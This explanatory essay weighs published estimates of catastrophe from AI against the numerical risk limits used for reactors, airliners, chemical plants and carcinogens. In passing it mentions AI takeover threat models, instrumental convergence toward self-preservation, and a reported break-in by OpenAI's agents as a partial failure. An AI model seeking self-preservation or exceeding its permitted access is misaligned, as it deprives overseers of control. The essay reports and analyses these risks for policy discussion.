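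Only 15 percent of the researchers she contacted took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. Her team tried to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague about the topic. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the result did not come only from committed worriers. But many of the answers were evidently first impressions, so they may still be inaccurate.

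Other respondents saw narrower versions of the question, one limited to the next 100 years and one to disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer to one of these was 10 percent, twice the figure for the broad question that includes it. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but a group with settled views would not rate a narrower outcome as more likely than the broader one that includes it.

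*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. He asked how far they agreed with statements such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", but didn't ask for probabilities. The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent with drives of its own. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent also thought that such risks are generally overstated.

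Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63 percent of his respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In Grace's survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or only somewhat higher probabilities.

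The most careful attempt to settle the disagreement by argument was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants explained their reasoning and could win prizes for persuading one another. By the end, the median AI specialist still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI specialists said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less.

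Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, if they had to trust anyone, because trained forecasters have often beaten experts in the past. But when the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored superforecasters and experts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well. Both beat educated members of the public by a wide margin. This also counts against Shendruk's claim that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, at least for forecasts over three years, though she may be right about forecasts over eighty years.

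Both groups had underestimated AI progress. That gives some reason to think their estimates of the danger were too low, because forecasters generally expect more danger when AI improves faster. For example, in May and June 2026 the institute's current panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The median expert gives this a 1 percent chance by 2050 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 5 percent chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

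| Who answered | Year | Event caused by AI | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | human extinction | by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | 2022 | human extinction | by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | human extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | none | 5% |
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | 2026 | over 10% of people die within five years | by 2050 | 1% |
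| | | | by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 2026 | over 10% of people die within five years | by 2050 | 5% |
| | | | by 2100 | 10% |

Hubinger's figure is well above all of these. He gives extinction more than a 10 percent chance within ten years. The median expert on the 2026 panel, even assuming rapid progress, gives a far less deadly event half that chance over more than twice the time. Others have given higher estimates than Hubinger. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put extinction at about 50 percent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

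Similar experts give much higher probabilities for milder events. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, including inequality and environmental harm. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 on current trends, but a loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. If an executive states a "ten percent chance of catastrophe" without defining catastrophe, most experts might agree or very few might, depending on what the executive means.

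Kestin and Soares tested how easily such numbers change. Soares, who runs an institute that warns of extinction from AI, spoke at Harvard in March 2026, and 89 audience members gave estimates before and after. The event lasted about an hour and included counterarguments. The median rose from the range around 50 percent to the range around 70 percent, although most people didn't change their answer. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their opinions aren't typical. Still, the event shifted estimates more than four months of debate had in the tournament, and newcomers' estimates shifted most.

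### Reasons to exaggerate and to understate

When nobody can check a number, people look at the motives of whoever gave it. Shendruk thinks that when AI insiders warn of extinction, someone very likely benefits from the hype. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and fear of the future can distract from present harms. One of her examples of such harm is a scam in which fraudsters used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. A large company might also welcome strict rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Benthall notes that the latest warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and acknowledges that he may benefit from the fear himself.

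Company leaders have equally good reasons to understate the danger. Customers prefer products they trust, and most pension funds would be troubled to learn that the head of a company they are about to invest in sees a one-in-four chance of things going "really, really badly". If the product later did serious harm, the victims' lawyers could quote the estimate to show that the company had foreseen it. A share offering adds to the pressure to understate the danger but also creates pressure to disclose it, because investors may sue a company that hid a serious risk from them. Coxon says that executives do soften their language for the press.

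The suspicion of hype doesn't fit everyone. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence before he co-founded OpenAI, and Coxon gave up his job when he issued his warning. Huang and Zuckerberg have as much to gain from excitement about AI as anyone, yet they dismiss the danger. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, marks people who lead or co-founded frontier developers as having a conflict of interest, with a note that this is not an accusation of dishonesty. That seems right. Amodei's financial interest is a reason for caution, but readers can't tell from it whether to adjust his 25 percent up or down.

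### Who has to prove what

Even if the critics are right that nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent or one in a million, that uncertainty doesn't justify assuming the lower figure. Someone who finds the two figures equally believable should put the overall chance at about 5 percent, the average of the two. They would have to be nearly certain that the 10 percent figure was wrong before the average fell to the sort of limit that regulators use.

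Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a government may not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They also warn against multiplying a made-up probability by billions of lives, because the result can seem to justify almost anything. The comparison with risk limits doesn't need that multiplication, but someone still has to bear the burden of proof. In dangerous industries the operator bears it, so a company can't open a nuclear plant just by arguing that its opponents are guessing about the risk. Russell wants the same rule for AI.

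That rule can't apply to every imagined danger. Astronomers don't have to prove that their radio signals won't attract hostile aliens. There has to be some evidence of danger first, and for reactors there is plenty, from physics and past accidents. There is less evidence for AI, but more than for hostile aliens. Many of the people who build AI are alarmed by it, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents is the kind of partial failure an engineer would want to include in a fault tree. Before the break-in, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that forecasts could in theory become better justified, though they didn't expect that to happen.

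Doing nothing also relies on a guess. AI Impacts argues that any policy on AI, including a decision to hurry, is a bet on how large the harms and benefits will be, and that hearing many informed guesses is better than relying on one that nobody admits to making. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats subjective estimates as useful for setting priorities, even though nobody can find an objective probability of doom. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. A reader who commented on their essay reasonably asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

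Shifting the burden of proof to the developers therefore seems justified, but it supports only the conclusion that no developer has shown its systems to be acceptably safe, not that the systems are unsafe. It also leaves open whether any amount of testing could show that they are acceptably safe.

### What a sincere belief proves

A landlord who believes his stairs have a one-in-ten chance of collapsing this year, but lets the flats anyway and tells nobody, is willing to gamble with his tenants' lives. The tenants would be right to think badly of him for that, even if an engineer then found that the stairs were sound and nobody had ever been in danger.

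Critics can judge an AI developer in the same way, by what its leaders sincerely believe the risk to be rather than by the true risk. The leaders may have a defence, such as that the danger would be greater without them, but they can't use Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as one. This argument is about conduct, however. A leader's belief alone can't prove that a company's AI is unsafe, just as a landlord's fear doesn't make sound stairs dangerous.

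The number may also be a figure of speech, as Axios suggested. If the landlord says "ten percent" to mean that he is seriously afraid for his tenants, nobody can divide his figure by a risk limit, but the tenants' complaint is still valid because he let the flats despite his fear. If he means only that he can't rule out a collapse, he believes no more than a careful landlord would, and the tenants can complain at most that he should have called the engineer sooner.

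Hubinger seems to mean his number. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, and he gave a period as well as a percentage. Christiano's figure is rough, but even a 1 percent chance of an AI takeover within a year would be frightening. Musk's estimate is harder to take literally, because he was partly repeating what Hinton calls a wild guess. Amodei's range hasn't changed and may by now be something of a stock answer, but his worry seems real, because he has since argued for slowing down his own industry.

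Judging developers by their leaders' beliefs rewards silence. Amodei has given critics a number to use against him, while Altman, who described the danger in words, has given them much less. If candour brought only blame, executives would soon stop answering questions about the risk. A regulator could avoid this by requiring an estimate from every developer, including those that say there is nothing to worry about, and asking each to publish the evidence and reasoning behind it.

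## How often a reactor or an airliner may fail

For its first two decades, the American nuclear industry had no official figure for how often a reactor might have a serious accident. Regulators identified the worst accidents they considered credible and required designs that could withstand them, but did not measure the remaining risk. Engineers had no method for calculating that risk until 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted in 1979, the NRC's advisers urged it to set numerical safety goals.

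### What a nuclear plant may add to its neighbours' risk

The NRC set two safety goals in 1986. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any member of the public, and nuclear power should be about as safe for society as competing ways of generating electricity, or safer. To measure progress towards these goals, the NRC chose two numerical targets. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

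Each objective caps a reactor's added risk of death at a thousandth of an ordinary American death rate. If about 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, the first allows a reactor to add 5 deaths per 10 million people. If about 2 in 1,000 die of cancer, the second allows 2 per million. A member of the public who commented on the NRC's latest reactor rule quoted both results and complained that their origin was unclear.

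The goals cover only deaths, so an accident that drove everyone out of a city for decades without killing anybody would not breach them. The NRC's staff raised this problem in 1997, citing Chernobyl, but the goals still do not cover contaminated land. The 1983 draft of the goals also left out sabotage, because nobody had a basis for measuring its risk. A limit on AI risk with the same exception would not cover people deliberately using a model to cause harm.

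The risk to a neighbour depends on the wind, the evacuation and where people live, so the NRC also sets targets for events at the plant itself. One target limits the chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats so much that it breaks down or melts, to less than one in 10,000 for each year a reactor runs. The NRC's advisers suggested this figure in 1980. The NRC adopted it for a trial in 1983, left it out of the final policy in 1986 and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The target allows a risk a hundred times higher than the one-in-a-million meltdown risk that Stuart Russell says society accepts.

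The other target limits large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away and could soon make them ill or kill them. The NRC sets it at one in 100,000 per reactor-year. This is a tenth of the core damage target, which makes sense if the containment building fails in no more than one core-damage accident in ten. NRC staff used existing risk studies to work out how rare such a release must be to meet the objective for deaths soon after an accident. They had also tried to define a "large release" that should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but gave up in 1993 because any definition would have been far stricter than the health objectives.

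Britain's upper limit on risk to a member of the public is one in 10,000 per year. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Chauncey Starr proposed the same limit for nuclear power because people normally accept risks of about that size in everyday life. The British limit is 200 times the American objective for quick deaths, but it is the most risk a plant may normally impose on anybody, while the American objective is a target for how safe plants should be. Britain's lower line, one in a million, is more comparable to the American objective.

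### Changes to the American rules in 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. In March 2026, while that revision was under way, the NRC approved Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors that it had been developing under a 2019 law. Applicants who use it propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets. They may use the 1986 health objectives but don't have to.

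Some commenters on the draft wanted firmer requirements. One asked for an "actual number set" for acceptable risk, and another worried that vague requirements would make it harder to keep new reactors as safe as existing ones. NRC staff replied that many requirements together ensure safety and that no single one decides whether a plant is "safe enough". They also avoided a universal limit on core damage because the term may have no useful meaning for some molten salt reactors, whose fuel is already liquid.

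In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop its rule, similar to ALARP, that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The dose limits would stay the same, but operators would no longer have to keep reducing doses below them. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that the agency was not lowering the standard for safety. The NRC plans to publish the final rule in February 2027, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

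Another July proposal, outlined in the NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), would sort possible accidents by how often the events that start them occur. The NRC would require cautious calculations for the more frequent events, allow more realistic ones for rarer events, and generally require nothing for the rarest. The NRC expects to finish the rule in December 2026.

American law therefore does not impose one fixed numerical risk limit on every reactor, and critics of AI companies overstate their case if they say it does. But the new flexibility under Part 53 would not help a developer whose leaders expect a ten percent chance of catastrophe, because an applicant still has to propose a target, show how its design meets it, and persuade the NRC that the result protects the public.

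### Where one in a billion comes from

Section 25.1309 of the US federal aviation regulations, which covers airliners' equipment and systems, requires any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets this as a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues use this figure as an example of a risk threshold, citing FAA guidance from 1988.

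1. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours from all causes.
2. About a tenth of those accidents resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems. That made one per 10 million hours, and regulators decided that new designs should do no worse.
3. Nobody could check this total until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft. Regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share. One in 10 million divided by 100 is one in a billion.

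A failure condition is the effect of one or more faults on the aircraft, such as losing all control of the tail. According to the guidance, the figure of 100 is arbitrary. If a complicated aircraft had 300 failure conditions and each only just met the limit, its systems would cause a serious accident about once every 3.3 million hours, three times as often as regulators intended.

The one-in-a-billion limit therefore covers a single failure condition, and is a thousandth of the accident rate that regulators started from. Dividing an AI leader's ten percent estimate by that limit would compare the total risk from AI with a tiny share of the risk from an aircraft. For a fair comparison, somebody would have to list the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered virus or an AI takeover, and give each a share of a total limit. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of accidents to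 write such a list.

Engineers can't test an aircraft for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so they use fault trees, which combine the failure chances of individual parts. If two independent controls each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Because controls that share a part can fail together, the FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems.

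Less severe failures have looser limits. The limit for a "hazardous" failure, which could kill a few people or leave the crew barely able to cope, is once in 10 million flight-hours. For a "major" failure, which makes the crew's work significantly harder, it is once in 100,000. Someone has to judge how severe a failure would be to determine which limit applies.

### How often reactors melt and airliners crash

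The world's nuclear power plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three major accidents melted the cores of five reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700. A few smaller and experimental reactors also partially melted, and including them would raise the rate.

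If every reactor had exactly met the American target of one in 10,000 a year, we would expect about two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. Chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time, so the record doesn't prove that the typical reactor was worse than the target. Five damaged cores would be more surprising if the reactors had failed independently, but three of the five were at Fukushima, where one tsunami knocked out the power that all three reactors needed for cooling.

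These accidents can't show whether the NRC's policy works, because Three Mile Island came before the policy and the other two plants were in the Soviet Union and Japan. The releases are also hard to compare with the target. Chernobyl's was large and early. Fukushima's was large, but many people nearby had left before the worst of it, and nobody died quickly from radiation. Counting only Chernobyl gives one large early release per 20,000 reactor-years, five times the target rate, although one accident is too few to estimate the true rate reliably.

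With 95 reactors that each just meet the core damage target, the United States would still have an almost 1 percent chance of core damage somewhere in the country each year, and about a 32 percent chance over 40 years. That is higher than Amodei's 25 percent, but core damage is far milder than anything he has in mind. The accident at Three Mile Island ruined a reactor, but the containment kept in most of the radioactive material, and studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

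Airlines provide much more data. In 2024 the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or one in 5.8 million. If the average flight lasts a little over two hours, that is about one fatal accident per 13 million flight-hours. The FAA's derivation used a rate of one serious accident per million hours, so flying has become much safer. The actual rate is still far above one in a billion because it includes accidents from all causes, while the limit applies to a single way the aircraft could fail.

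Airlines operate so many flights that they soon discover, possibly through a crash, if a new aircraft is much more dangerous than its designers calculated.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. False readings from one sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushes the nose down, until the pilots lost control.

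The one-in-a-billion limit did not prevent this, because Boeing had never applied it to a false activation of MCAS. The company had rated that failure "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in certain extreme manoeuvres. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it. Boeing had not tested how they would cope with the other alarms a bad sensor would set off at the same time. If it had rated the failure "catastrophic", it could not have let MCAS depend on a single sensor.

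After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to respond, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. By early December, FAA staff had also estimated that if nobody fixed the problem, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet that would eventually number some 4,800 aircraft, or one every two or three years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, also after a false activation of MCAS, and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, European regulators the day after that, and the FAA on 13 March.

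If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 to 45 years, the fleet would fly roughly 430 to 650 million hours. Fifteen crashes in that time would be about 23 to 35 per billion hours. The failure had turned out to be catastrophic, so it should have happened no more than once per billion hours.

The FAA's decision not to ground the aircraft is easier to understand if the risk is counted only over the short period before the repair. Perhaps 350 of the aircraft were flying between the two crashes, for a total of around 400,000 hours. By the FAA's own estimate, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1 percent. The agency could weigh that chance against the certain cost of grounding hundreds of aircraft, and expect the new software to arrive before the cumulative risk became large.

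But a 1 percent chance of losing a full airliner is a serious risk, and the second crash suggests that the true chance was higher. The MAX had made about half a million flights when it was grounded, so it had crashed about four times per million flights, more than 20 times the rate for all airliners in 2024. The FAA's analysis had assumed that almost every crew would handle a false activation correctly, much as Boeing had wrongly assumed.

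The FAA knowingly let the 737 MAX fly with a risk far above its own limit, but that is a poor excuse for AI developers, because few people regard the decision as a model to follow. The United States later grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules for approving new aircraft. A developer who says that the serious danger lies in later models, and that researchers will have solved the problem by then, is relying on an accurate risk estimate and a timely fix, as the FAA did.

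### What happens when a risk is above the limit

The NRC's figure for core damage mostly serves as a design target. In 1990 the NRC decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain to use its numerical objectives as licensing requirements. By then the industry had chosen a target ten times stricter for new designs, which the NRC praised but refused to make compulsory. A plant above the NRC's target can keep running, but if its owner wants to change the terms of its licence, the NRC expects the change to lower the risk or leave it the same.

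The FAA's figure is closer to a licensing condition, because a manufacturer has to show that each catastrophic failure is extremely improbable before the FAA approves the design. But as the 737 MAX showed, approval does not lapse automatically when someone later calculates a higher risk.

| Number | What it covers | Main use | What follows if the risk is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | core damage at an American reactor | design target | the NRC expects licence changes not to add risk |
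| 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | large early release from an American reactor | design target | the same |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | death of a member of the public near a British plant | upper limit | the plant must change or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour | one catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | licensing condition | the FAA should not approve the design |

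Orders to shut down usually depend on something an inspector can see. An American reactor's licence may require it to shut down if, for example, a backup generator has been out of order for too long. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. It did not need to calculate the chance of a meltdown first. The new Part 53 rules keep this distinction between visible problems and calculated risk. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a guide to the rules by the law firm K&L Gates, quotes the NRC as saying that its risk objectives "do not constitute a real-time requirement".

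Breaking a rule does not always lead to a shutdown either. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has complained that nearly four dozen reactors were still operating although they had never met the fire protection rules the NRC adopted in 1981. In 2001 the NRC asked the owners of some reactors to check for cracks by the end of the year, but it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run until the following February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

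A stated ten percent chance of catastrophe is therefore not enough to show that a regulator would close an AI company immediately. Regulators often give operators of existing reactors and airliners time to fix a problem. They give new designs less leeway, because the builder has to satisfy the regulator before anyone starts the reactor or boards the plane. Hubinger's estimate is mostly about AI systems that nobody has built yet, so developers should expect regulators to treat those systems like new designs and ask for evidence that they will be safe enough to switch on.

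## How many deaths a chemical plant or a toxic substance may cause

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed an estimated 3,000 people, according to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook. The Netherlands, where many people live near chemical plants, sets one standard for individual risk and another for the societal risk of such disasters.

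### The risk at one address

Dutch law allows a chemical plant to add at most a one-in-a-million chance of death per year at any place where people live. Officials calculate this risk for an imaginary person who stays outdoors there, unprotected, day and night, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for Dutch local authorities.

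Suppose a storage tank has a one-in-100,000 chance of exploding each year, and an explosion would have a 5 percent chance of killing someone in the garden of the nearest house. The yearly risk in the garden is 0.00001 × 0.05, or 0.5 in a million, which is within the limit. With three such tanks, the risk would be 1.5 in a million, and the house would be too close.

Officials draw a contour around the plant by connecting places with equal risk. Homes, schools and hospitals are not allowed inside the one-in-a-million contour, but officials have more leeway over less vulnerable buildings such as sports halls. The limit does not cover the plant's workers.

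TU Delft calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, throughout life, would shorten the average life by about one day. A yearly risk of one in 10,000, Britain's upper limit for the public, would shorten it by about 117 days.

Nobody can measure such a small risk directly, so Dutch officials rely on a computer model. When the State Secretary for Infrastructure and Water Management (2024) proposed a new version, consultants tested its effect on 59 companies. The area inside the contour grew at 19 of them, and one vulnerable building ended up inside it, although nothing at the plants had changed. Engineers know far more about chlorine leaks than anyone knows about AI takeovers, but their risk estimates still depend on which version of the model they use.

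### Adding up accidents on an F-N curve

For societal risk, Dutch officials have traditionally compared each plant with a line on a graph:

F = 0.001 / N²

Under Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), the current rule in the industrial province around Rotterdam, an accident that kills ten or more people should happen at most once in 100,000 years. The maximum frequency falls to once in 10 million years for accidents that kill 100 or more, and once in a billion years for those that kill 1,000 or more. The scale starts at ten deaths.

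A hypothetical plant could have three accidents: a fire in the loading yard that kills 12 neighbours, a tank explosion that kills 60, and a cloud of chlorine that kills 400. F for each death toll is the sum of the chances of all the accidents that kill at least that many people.

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Chance of this accident, per million years | Chance of N or more deaths (F), per million years | Dutch line at N, per million years |
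|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 12 | 5 | 5.21 | 6.94 |
| Explosion | 60 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Chlorine cloud | 400 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00625 |

All three accidents kill at least 12 people, so F at 12 deaths is 5 + 0.2 + 0.01, or 5.21. Above 12 deaths F no longer includes the fire, and above 60 it no longer includes the explosion. The plant's F-N curve is therefore flat between one death toll and the next. The Dutch line keeps falling along each flat stretch, so the plant comes closest to exceeding it at the right-hand end of each stretch.

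The plant passes at 12 and 60 deaths but fails at 400, where its risk is 1.6 times the line. To pass, the operator could halve the chance of a chlorine leak, or store less chlorine so that the worst cloud would kill 300 people instead of 400. At 300 deaths, the line allows a higher risk of 0.011 per million years.

### What the slope means

F-N graphs usually have logarithmic scales, on which each step along an axis multiplies the number by ten. On these scales, the Dutch formula is a straight line with a slope of −2. TU Delft gives the general form as F = C / N^α, where C sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. An accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer if α is 1, and 100 times rarer if α is 2.

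If the line has a slope of −1, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. A steeper line requires more protection against a large accident than its average death toll would justify.

Over a million years, the imaginary plant would kill an average of 76 people: 60 in fires, 12 in explosions and four in chlorine clouds. The chlorine cloud accounts for only about 5 percent of the expected deaths, but it alone puts the plant over the limit. Cutting the cloud's death toll from 400 to 300 would bring the plant within the limit and save, on average, one life in a million years.

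People who favour a steep line argue that large disasters do harm beyond the individual deaths, not that each death matters more to the person who dies. A town that loses several thousand people may be unable to run its schools and hospitals, which it could still do after losing 12. Provincie Zuid-Holland says its line is meant to prevent the disruption of society. TU Delft also mentions the public's aversion to accidents that kill many people at once.

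The main objection to a steep line is that it can direct money towards very rare accidents when the same money would save more lives elsewhere. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, came to share some of this doubt. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, noted that researchers had questioned giving extra mathematical weight to large accidents. It told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead.

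The height of the Dutch line is also a choice. TU Delft shows that C = 0.001 fits a national limit shared among 1,000 plants. Suppose each plant could have only one kind of accident, which would kill N people and has a yearly chance of exactly 0.001/N². Yearly deaths across the country would then have a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of about one. The national limit requires the average yearly deaths plus three standard deviations to be at most three. The average is tiny when N is large, so the 1,000 plants together would just about meet the limit. If the country had only ten plants, the same calculation would allow each of them a risk 100 times higher.

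### Britain's one in 5,000

HSE proposed a much looser limit for large accidents. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as an intolerable risk if its chance is above one in 5,000 per year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as all the chemical works that one company runs on one site.

HSE based its criterion on a political decision about the danger that industrial installations posed to people living around Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed HSE's study of that danger, and ministers decided that, after some improvements, the risk was just tolerable. The criterion therefore reflects what a government accepted for installations that already existed.

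HSE published only the point at 50 deaths. Its guidance for chemical sites extended that point into a line with a slope of −1, which gives F = 0.01 / N. The British and Dutch lines move further apart as the number of deaths rises.

| Deaths | Dutch line, per year | British line, per year | How many times looser the British line is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
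| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

The table somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the ALARP duty still applies to a plant below the British line. HSE assumed in its guidance that the risk becomes broadly acceptable at 100 times below that line. For 50 deaths, that would be one in 500,000, still five times looser than the Dutch figure.

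The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) concluded that European practice had converged on the Dutch limits, both the one-in-a-million limit on individual risk and the limit on large accidents, which falls steeply as the number of deaths rises. If that is right, Britain was a major exception.

The Netherlands has since moved away from the line. Under a law that took effect on 1 January 2024, officials must still consider the risk of large accidents but no longer have to calculate it. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving reports that an evaluation found F-N curves a poor match for how officials and residents think about danger. The government therefore introduced maps of the areas where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The province of Zuid-Holland kept the calculation because it has so many people and so much industry,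 according to its *Beleidsregels externe veiligheid conform de Omgevingswet* (2023). The one-in-a-million limit on individual risk remains national law.

The status of Britain's criterion is also uncertain. HSE moved the 2001 document that contains it to the National Archive and is republishing its framework online, though it says it does not intend to change the principles (HSE, 2025). Also, under the withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE's policy was not to force a company to reduce a risk that was high for society but not for any individual.

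### Cancer risk over a lifetime

Toxic substances often kill slowly. Somebody who drinks from a polluted well may develop cancer decades later, and doctors usually can't tell whether the water caused it. American health agencies therefore estimate the extra lifetime chance of cancer from a given exposure, as described in *Evaluate the Evidence to Examine Cancer Effects*, guidance from the federal health agency ATSDR.

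The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally uses a cancer risk range of one in 10,000 to one in a million. According to *Risk Characterization*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin, the EPA assesses a polluted site by adding up the cancer risk from all its pollution for a person with the highest exposure that could reasonably be expected. If the total is below one in 10,000, the EPA generally doesn't require a clean-up. Officials may still order one when the risk is between one in 10,000 and one in a million, but they have to explain why.

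Dividing these figures by a lifetime of about 70 years gives the risk per year. One in 10,000 becomes one in 700,000, and one in a million becomes one in 70 million. These yearly figures are averages, because most cancers occur late in life. The figures also count people who get cancer and recover, so the risk of death is lower.

The EPA's upper figure and Britain's upper limit for the public are both one in 10,000, but the British limit is yearly. Over a 70-year lifetime, it adds up to about 0.7 percent, or 70 times the EPA's figure.

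### The benzene ruling

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, but OSHA had not estimated how many workers the stricter limit would save. The oil industry sued, and in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) the Supreme Court struck the rule down.

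Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that a safe workplace doesn't have to be free of all risk, and that OSHA first had to show that workers faced a significant one. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 percent benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Stevens said the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and left OSHA to decide where in the million-fold range between these examples a risk becomes significant.

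The gap between the two examples is smaller than it looks, because the first gives the risk from a single drink and the second gives the risk from regular exposure. Five drinks of chlorinated water a day for 70 years add up to about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk is about one in 8,000, slightly above the top of the EPA's range. If a polluted site caused that same lifetime risk, it could justify a clean-up, even though the Court used chlorinated water as its example of a trivial risk.

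The ruling also shows that society does not always make companies prove their products safe. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers need approval before they start, but the Court required OSHA to produce evidence of danger before restricting benzene. If a law on AI worked the same way, a government would have to show that the risk was significant before it could restrict developers. It wouldn't need certainty, since Stevens allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

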